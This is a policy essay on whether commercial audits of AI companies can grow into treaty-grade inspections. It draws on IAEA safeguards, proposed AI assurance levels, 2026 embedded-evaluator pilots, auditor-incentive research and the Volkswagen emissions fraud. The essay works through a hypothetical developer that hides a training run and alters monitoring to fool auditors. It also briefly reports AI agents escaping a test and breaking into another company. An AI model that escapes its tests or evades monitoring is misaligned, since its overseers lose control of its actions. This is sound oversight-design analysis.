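Under its existing agreements, the IAEA could analyse everything it knew about a state, ask for design information earlier, make unannounced visits to declared facilities and take environmental samples there. An inspector might wipe a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory would examine the particles it picked up. Particles of highly enriched uranium in a building that supposedly handled only natural uranium would need explaining. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute describes the Action Team's use of this technique and ranks it among the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

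The measures that needed new authority became the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. Richard Hooper, who managed Programme 93+2, lists its main elements in an article for the IAEA (2003). A state that accepts the protocol must open its whole fuel cycle to inspectors and report related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also collect environmental samples away from declared locations when the IAEA considers it necessary.

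The table compares these powers with those that came before. The rights in the middle column applied only to Iraq.

| | Ordinary inspections before 1991 | Action Team in Iraq | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Safeguards agreement | Security Council ceasefire resolution | Safeguards agreement plus a protocol the state chooses to accept |
| Places | Agreed points in declared facilities; elsewhere only by special inspection | Anywhere in the country | All buildings on nuclear sites, and other nuclear-related locations |
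| Timing | Mostly scheduled | Any time, unannounced | Short notice |
| Information | Facility designs and material accounts | Any document on request | Wider declarations, compared with outside sources |
| People | Those the state makes available | Anyone the team needs to interview | No general right to interview whomever inspectors choose |

Baute believes that inspectors with the protocol's powers would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, because Tuwaitha was a declared site and inspectors would have had access to its other buildings. It is less clear that they would have found the enrichment plant at Tarmiya, 60 kilometres from Baghdad, without being told where to look. Baute himself objects when newspapers describe the protocol as "anytime, anywhere" access.

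By 2020, according to Carlson and colleagues, 54 of the 63 states with both comprehensive agreements and nuclear facilities had accepted these terms by bringing an Additional Protocol into force. In the others, the IAEA says it cannot conclude that all nuclear material has remained in peaceful use.

### Judging the state as a whole

The reform also changed how the IAEA reaches its conclusions. Before 1991 it assessed one facility at a time, and a state passed if the nuclear material accounts balanced at every facility. It now examines a state's entire nuclear programme and checks whether the parts are consistent with one another, an approach it calls the state-level concept.

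According to Hooper, analysts check whether the uranium a state mines and imports matches what its declared reactors and plants would use. They do the same for imported equipment, and ask whether the state's research fits its stated plans. They also consider each plausible way the state could acquire weapons material, including secret plants and the misuse of declared ones. The staff collect all this in a State Evaluation Report, which senior managers review, and the staff raise any inconsistency with the government concerned.

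Analysts could look for undeclared AI data centres by comparing a country's chip imports and electricity use with the data centres it has declared. A SOC 2 auditor does not add up the client's purchases to see whether it owns another system.

*Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, by Bytchkov and Carlson, describes the old and new approaches as resting on the same reasoning, that a violation should leave signs inspectors can detect. The approaches differ in where inspectors look and how they measure a violation. Under the old approach, accountancy, inspectors look for the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material. Under the new one, even a tiny amount of undeclared material can matter if it shows that a state is secretly learning to enrich uranium.

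Once the IAEA has looked for undeclared activity and is satisfied about that as well as declared material, it can do less routine checking of the declared material. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that inspectors might visit once a year rather than four times. This is nearly the reverse of the hope that a good record at declared sites will reassure governments about hidden ones.

The state-level approach has limits. As of 2018, the IAEA had reached the stronger conclusion for 42 of the 53 non-nuclear-weapon states that had nuclear facilities, comprehensive agreements and Additional Protocols. Hans Blix, the agency's director during the reform, told its board that no system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities.

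### Audit reports as a substitute for inspection

Audits could also get in the way of inspection. A large cloud provider can't easily let thousands of customers tour its buildings, so it can hire an auditor and give every customer the same report, as AWS does. This makes sense for questions about ordinary security. But the provider gets used to answering questions with a document, and a government that asked to see a server hall might receive a SOC 2 report instead.

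How far the report replaces a visit depends on the contract, particularly the data-processing terms, which govern how a provider handles customers' personal data. The report is only a first step if the customer can find it inadequate and insist on a visit, but if the provider can treat it as a full answer, the customer has given up its own inspection in return for someone else's. A treaty would need to give inspectors the right to insist on a visit even after they receive a report.

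Iraq shows that a narrow check can continue after a broad one has stopped. The Action Team's inspections ended in December 1998, and by June 2001 it still had not been able to return. But ordinary safeguards inspectors visited Tuwaitha in January 2000, 2001 and 2002. The IAEA (2002) reported that on the last of these visits seven experts spent five days verifying sealed stocks of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and that Iraq provided the necessary cooperation.

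A government with a secret programme could have allowed such a visit at little risk. Inspectors with broader powers returned in November 2002 and by the following March had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, a finding the January visits could not have established.

### Bargaining for audit-like terms

Companies might also ask governments to write a treaty that resembles the audits they know. A firm used to SOC 2 could request a fixed scope, several weeks' notice, a choice of inspector and a list of tests agreed in advance. Each request would seem reasonable to its compliance staff, but granting all of them would leave inspectors with weaker rights than the IAEA had in Iraq in the 1980s.

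The evidence for this concern comes from governments rather than AI companies. When states negotiated the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, one of them proposed that inspections should concern "solely" the material a state had reported. The others rejected the idea, but it resurfaced in 2012, when Russia and several other states challenged the IAEA's state-level concept. Some critics argued that the agency could verify the completeness of a state's declarations only if the state had an Additional Protocol. Others accepted that the agency could follow up signs of undeclared activity but denied that it had a right to look for them.

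Rockwood considers these arguments disingenuous and warns that accepting them could return safeguards to their pre-1991 condition. The critics also worried, more reasonably, that broad judgements about a whole state could be subjective or political. After two years of debate, the IAEA's members kept the concept but required the agency to apply it strictly within existing agreements and to consult the states involved.

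This history supports the claim that inspected parties push for narrower checks, but it does not show that they do so because they have experienced narrow checks. Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, does not even have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Governments and companies have reasons to protect their secrets whether or not anyone has audited them. Audits may merely give companies ready-made wording for demands they would have made anyway.

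### What the reforms built on

People who think audits are good preparation can also cite Iraq. Bytchkov and Carlson stress that after 1991 the IAEA extended its old checks on the accuracy of accounts and added new ones to look for undeclared activity, rather than starting again. Carlson and colleagues think the agency was fortunate to have some 20 years to build its methods before it faced the harder problem. The Action Team drew many of its inspectors from the safeguards department and used its first visit to Tuwaitha to establish a technical baseline for later inspections.

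South Africa is better evidence for the value of old records. After it signed a comprehensive agreement in 1991, the IAEA's board asked for a check on whether its first declaration was complete. Inspectors compared the operating histories of its nuclear facilities with other information until they had resolved the inconsistencies. Hooper describes the process as long and difficult but eventually successful, and attributes the success largely to South Africa's cooperation, which went beyond its legal obligations. North Korea also cooperated at first, but became less cooperative as problems surfaced. Hooper thinks no inspectorate can settle whether a declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from the state.

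An AI company with years of reliable inventories and change records would be better able to help inspectors in this way, and the argument from Iraq does not remove that benefit. But the cooperative system changed only after a war had exposed its failure, and the IAEA was still completing the change nearly three decades later. That system also had a legal foundation that commercial audits lack, because states already had a duty to declare everything. A treaty would have to create that duty for AI companies before anyone could base a search on their records.

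## The case for a scale running from one to the other

A commercial audit and a treaty inspection may be two ends of one scale. On this view, an auditor who gains more access, more time and more independence from the company gradually becomes an inspector, and at some point starts to catch companies that lie. Governments could then begin with the audits that AI companies already accept and strengthen them in stages.

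*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best. The level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion justifies. AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, while AAL-4 would give "treaty-grade" confirmation of the risks a company poses. AAL-4 is meant to connect research on auditing with research on arms-control verification. One intended use is checking whether the United States and China are keeping to shared safety standards.

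Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies. They know current practice well but have an interest in more audits being done. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when they wrote in January 2026, so the upper half of their scale is an untested design.

### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company that runs it. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may study the flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may change its filters or tools after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. Or the company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, exposed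 to theft. Treating OneTrust's SOC 2 report on a single product as a verdict on the whole company would be the same kind of mistake.

Auditors at each level should be able to rule out more of these errors than those at the level below.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
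| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, whom the company does not pay; an oversight body can inspect their work | Several independently selected teams, probably with governments involved |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
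| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026, with investment in standard methods and ways to protect secrets | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

The cost figures are loose. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to them and give one estimate for AAL-3 and AAL-4 together.

At AAL-1, auditors test a particular system from outside, through the interface that ordinary software uses to send it requests. The developer provides several versions of the system, lets the auditors switch off some safety filters, and supplies an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the system. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and interview a few key employees. This can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in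 the safeguards, and obvious gaps between the developer's policies and its documents. Because the auditors largely trust the developer's statements, they cannot detect anything it deliberately hides.

AAL-2 auditors see some of the system's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. They also read the company's unredacted safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests, check whether the model is concealing what it can do, and confirm that it is the one customers use. These checks should reveal negligence, cherry-picked test results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas the auditors examine. But the auditors assume that those areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

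At AAL-3, the auditors presume that everything the company does is in scope. They have full access to all its models and can examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. They read internal communications about safety as they appear, while software watches for changes in the models and for undisclosed training. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch most concealment. They also say that a very sceptical party would still refuse to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, because the auditors have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

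AAL-4 auditors assume that a well-funded company will take every opportunity to cheat. They use logs that reveal tampering, verify chips' identities cryptographically and take sample chips apart to look for alterations. They arrive unannounced, offer rewards to whistleblowers and employ people to attack the verification system. An entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat them.

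Auditors distinguish errors, which are honest mistakes, from fraud, which is intentional. According to Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company that met their current recommendations would therefore still not have passed an audit designed to detect determined deception.

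### A concealed training run

Suppose a developer with 50,000 chips has promised to disclose every training run above 10^25 operations. It secretly trains a model on 10,000 of them for 60 days. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, the run uses about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. The developer records the work as serving customers and keeps the finished model for its own researchers. These numbers are invented, but they help show where on the scale the run would be detected.

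AAL-1 auditors would almost certainly miss the run. They are testing a different model, and they could not learn from its answers that another one exists. The developer would leave the run out of its written statement about its training.

At AAL-2, the auditors would receive the allocation records, which would falsely show 10,000 chips serving customers for two months. If they sampled 20 of 200 entries, they would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the false one and would then have to notice that it was false. If the developer had deleted the entry, the auditors would have no chance of finding it by sampling. An employee might accidentally reveal something in an interview, but Brundage and colleagues still list undisclosed training runs among the things AAL-2 cannot detect.

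Auditors should be able to detect the run at AAL-3 through compute accounting, which means tracking the company's computing power and checking that it was used as described. They could compare the supposed customer work with the requests customers sent. During those 60 days, a fifth of the company's capacity would have no matching requests. Auditors would have to check often, because over a whole year the run uses only 3.3% of capacity (600,000 of 18.25 million chip-days), which could easily fall within measurement error. Auditors who could read internal messages and interview anyone might also hear about the new model from the people using it.

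The developer could respond by altering the monitoring software so that the 10,000 chips appeared to be answering customers' requests. Brundage and colleagues think this kind of deception could get past AAL-3. AAL-4 auditors would try to catch it by checking the monitoring as well as the records it produces. For example, they could require each chip to sign a record of its work, then visit the server hall unannounced to examine the chips. If they used several teams with no shared dependencies, the developer could not succeed by fooling or corrupting only one.

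Even an AAL-4 audit might miss chips that the developer had rented under another company's name, in a building unknown to the auditors. The auditors might still find a payment or meet an engineer who had worked there, or a whistleblower might claim a reward for reporting the site. Otherwise, somebody would have to search for the data centre using evidence from outside the company.

### More of the same or a different relation

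Much of the difference between the levels is one of degree. An AAL-3 auditor has all the access an AAL-2 auditor has, and more. The skills also carry over, since people who can reproduce a company's tests at AAL-2 would need to do the same at AAL-3. Refusing access has similar consequences at both ends of the scale. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason, as accounting standards already provide, much as the IAEA treats a state's refusal as an anomaly.

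But AAL-3 also requires the company to give up control over the audit. It can no longer limit the audit to one product, stop the auditors from looking into something else or pay their fees. A company can move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 mainly by spending more money and releasing more documents, but to reach AAL-3 it has to transfer powers to someone else, or a government has to take them away. AAL-4 adds teams that others select, visits without notice and probably a role for governments, which Brundage and colleagues think the auditors would need for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national-security information. The relationship therefore starts to change at AAL-3, before the scale reaches any level that Brundage and colleagues compare to a treaty.

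The cost estimates support the same conclusion. Several million dollars a year is a small sum for companies that, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. If money were the main obstacle, they could already have paid to move up the scale.

Technology is a more serious obstacle, at least for AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues cite trials in which the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on evaluations inside secure enclaves, protected areas of Nvidia H100 chips where each side can keep its secrets from the other. So far, these trials have involved only small systems not in commercial use. AAL-4 auditors would need such tools to work across all the systems that affect a company's risks, even while the company was trying to defeat them.

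The levels also combine several things that can vary separately. An auditor may have wide access but depend on the company for its income, or be financially independent but see very little. Brundage and colleagues expect access and independence to rise together, and a well-designed regime might ensure this. But the arrangements companies and governments made in 2026 show that one can rise without the other.

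### The commitments of 2026

The table covers four of these arrangements. The OpenAI row follows the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes one of four pilots OpenAI has agreed to.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | May the auditor look for what the company has not disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | The auditor clause does not say | The company, around its own controls | The clause does not mention it |
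| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | The statute | Only as far as checking compliance requires |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled when Anthropic named Accenture | The pledge of employee-like access suggests so |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | The two agree it; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Only within what OpenAI makes available |

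President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to its text, each company promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor makes much the same assessment.

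Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. A company could probably keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit, and the auditor would not have to ask whether any training had taken place outside the controls. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which makes directors more likely to hear bad news but does not bring in anyone from outside.

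*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the provision in Illinois's SB 315 that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance". The duties the auditor must check include publishing a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Because the state sets these duties, a developer cannot exclude them from the audit the way it could exclude an optional SOC 2 category. An auditor might find an undisclosed training run if hiding it had broken one of these duties, but a duty to check compliance is narrower than a right to search the company.

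As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of auditor misconduct. Enrolment could make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it would not give the rest more access, so on its own it would not move an audit up the scale.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most ambitious promises of 2026 concern embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried this at Anthropic in March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company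 that hosts AI models.

The investigators had only six days on site at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure, and that there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Neither exercise was longer than an AAL-1 audit, although the investigators saw internal systems that AAL-1 would not normally cover.

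In September, Anthropic's chief executive went much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated training and safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access.

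If Anthropic carries out this pledge in full, its evaluations will roughly match AAL-3 in access and duration but not in independence. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, an arrangement that would come closer to the independence AAL-3 requires.

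Publication has been another point of dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Both companies reasonably fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, but outsiders may need those same details to judge the risk.

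OpenAI's pilots, announced on November 16, mix the levels the opposite way. Transluce will take no payment, as AAL-3 requires, but its first assessment lasts six weeks, about as long as an AAL-1 audit. Its staff will see a handful of models, selected tests and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level", but it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know some of what it could not check.

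The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but objects that none of the four tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired all three, which gives them a reason to be critical, but the terms the assessors have published support much of their complaint.

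Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and access to anything the evaluators request unless the developer can give a specific reason to refuse. They also list unannounced visits as an option, and want serious problems to go to a government body if nothing else has resolved them. Such an arrangement would have several features of AAL-3 and a few of AAL-4, but a company would still have to agree to it.

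An audit on OpenAI's current terms would be unlikely to catch the developer with the concealed training run. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run and may learn a great deal about how the model misbehaves. But METR can see only the records of that run, so it would have to take OpenAI's word that there was no larger one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI itself described the scope as narrower than the one METR had proposed.

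Apollo Research would have a better chance of hearing about a hidden run. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They can talk mainly to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. An AI safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. For now, if an employee not on the approved list came forward about a secret training run, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth.

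## Whether an audit the firm chooses and pays for catches a firm that lies

Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and OpenAI chose the organisations that will assess its models. This gives the evaluators a reason to keep the companies happy, though it doesn't prove they will soften their findings. The best evidence on how auditors behave when the client chooses and pays them comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

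### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Gujarat High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the audit firm. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and the gases from the boiler, and send a report to the factory and the regulator.

The court included some safeguards. Audit teams must be recertified every two years and can audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

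Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile mill would cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors could win business by being known as lenient.

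The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. The researchers randomly chose 233 to work under new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees (about $900), it covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
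3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some factories that were still audited under the old rules. The auditors of those factories had not been told to expect the visits, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found at the same outlets, under both sets of rules.

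The table shows the results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant that factory boilers emit.

| Share of particulate readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a false figure would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low.

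Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported almost 85% of readings as within the limits, but backchecks found 56%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors concealed roughly two in three violations under the old rules and about one in seven under the new rules. These fractions are approximate because they come from net differences between readings taken on different days.

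In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations at the factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was just over the limit.

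The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. It depends partly on very high readings from a few factories under the old rules, and capping those readings reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think the readings were genuine, because the same factories had long records of violations.

### Four changes in one package

The researchers in Gujarat introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. It doesn't prove that paying auditors from a central pool makes them honest on its own.

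There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. Accuracy bonuses began only in the second year, when the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

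Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not supervised can go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor subject to backchecks can still gain business by being lenient. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the samples. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is economic theory, not a result of the experiment.

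Transluce will take no fee for its work with OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI chose Transluce and can decide whether to invite it back, and nobody has announced a second team to repeat a sample of its tests. The arrangement therefore adopts one part of a package whose parts have only been tested together.

Backchecks would also be harder for some AI audits than for factories. A second team can resample a factory's chimney, and it could rerun a test of a model's hacking ability or recount the chips in a rack. But it could not check in the same way whether an auditor was right to find a company's safety case convincing, because two honest experts might disagree. So a bonus for accuracy would have to depend on the parts of the audit that a second team can measure.

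Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries, and that two years may be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and backcheckers. They also suggest that auditors should stay with a client for more than a year when its books take a long time to learn. This probably applies to AI developers, since each new evaluator would have to learn how the company trains its models. But a longer stay also gives the company more time to win the evaluator over.

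### Auditors who return to the same factory

Research on supply chains gives some idea of how familiarity affects auditors. Global brands often require suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and safety, and hire audit companies to check. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

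Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before. Teams with more professional training reported more violations, and all-male teams reported fewer than teams that included women. Two honest teams might therefore produce different reports on the same factory.

This study is much larger than the Gujarat experiment but less conclusive. The researchers didn't assign auditors at random, and they knew only how many violations each team had reported, not how many there were. A returning auditor might have reported fewer violations because the factory had improved. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. The study is stronger evidence that the choice of auditor affects the report than that auditors lie for clients.

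The result about returning auditors is the most relevant to AI companies. A cloud provider that produces SOC 2 reports continuously may have the same auditors year after year. They will know where to look, but they may have stopped questioning explanations they accepted the first time. Replacing some of the team each year would bring in new people while keeping some of what the earlier auditors had learned.

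### What auditors must do about fraud

Under US and international standards, a financial auditor must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The audit team must discuss how managers might commit fraud, assess the risk, and test accounting entries for signs that managers have overridden the controls.

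The same standards warn that auditors are less likely to find fraud than error, because people who commit fraud try to hide it. Fraud by senior managers is even harder to find, since they can forge records, instruct employees to lie or switch off a control that works for everyone else.

A SOC 2 examination follows the AICPA's attestation standards, which require less. The auditor must ask whether anyone knows of actual, suspected or alleged fraud affecting what is being examined, and must respond to signs of it. But the examination covers only the system management describes, so these duties do not extend to a data centre left out of the description.

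Investigators' records give a rough idea of how often outside auditors uncover fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases worldwide. Tips exposed 43% of them and internal auditors 15%. Outside auditors exposed about 2%, although they examined the accounts of 83% of the victims. These percentages imply that outside auditors were the first to detect fewer than 50 of roughly 2,000 frauds at organisations that employed them.

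The figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. The median loss was $104,000, which would not be material at a large company, so many of these frauds were smaller than what a financial audit is meant to detect. When external auditors did find a fraud, the median loss was more than three times as high. Audits may also deter fraud, but the data include only frauds that were committed and discovered.

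In another respect, the figure is too high as a guide to AI. ACFE counts frauds that people commit against their own employers, whose managers normally want the auditor to succeed. If an AI developer were hiding a training run from a regulator, its managers would be deceiving the auditor and would control most of the evidence. Even within ACFE's cases, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees.

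Surprise audits have a better record. Organisations that used them had median losses of $74,000 and detected fraud after 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months at organisations that did not. Only 44% of the victims used them. The differences in losses and detection time are correlations, and organisations that pay for surprise audits probably take other precautions too. Organisations with external audits also lost less than those without, but they were larger on average and had more other controls.

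More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. An auditor who can talk freely to staff may therefore learn more than one who only tests records. The terms of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI restrict such conversations.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years because the company had written software to recognise the test procedure, which was public. The tests put a car on rollers in a laboratory and run it through a fixed pattern of speeds. The instruments were accurate and the results did not depend on anyone favouring the company, so paying the tester differently would not have exposed the cheating.

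According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. The software ran the emissions controls fully when it detected a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

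Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before, while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit.

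The road tests did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

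The fraud worked because Volkswagen knew what the test would look like. The Gujarat experiment had a similar weakness because auditors under both sets of rules arranged their visits in advance. A factory could have run its filters harder on the day of the visit, and a better-paid auditor would have honestly recorded the clean reading. The backcheckers had the advantage of arriving unannounced.

A company audited for SOC 2 knows the criteria, the period and often the kind of evidence the auditor will request. That is reasonable when the audit is meant to help the company run good controls. But an audit meant to find out whether an AI firm moves forbidden work off its chips before each visit needs some unpredictable tests. The auditor could compare power use on the day of the visit with power use in the weeks before and after, or return a few days later to repeat a measurement.

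The Volkswagen case also shows the limits of a surprise test. The researchers could rent or borrow cars and drive them without the company's permission because the cars were on sale to the public. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but not a model that a developer uses only internally or the chips in its data centre.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower alleged that Delve, a start-up selling software that helps companies prepare for audits, had given customers only the appearance of an audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the claim that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing.

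Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* says that Delve has disputed aspects of the claims and that the situation is still unfolding. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* repeats a more specific allegation, that 493 of 494 leaked reports were almost identical and shared the same typo. It also says that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower, and that a class action followed.

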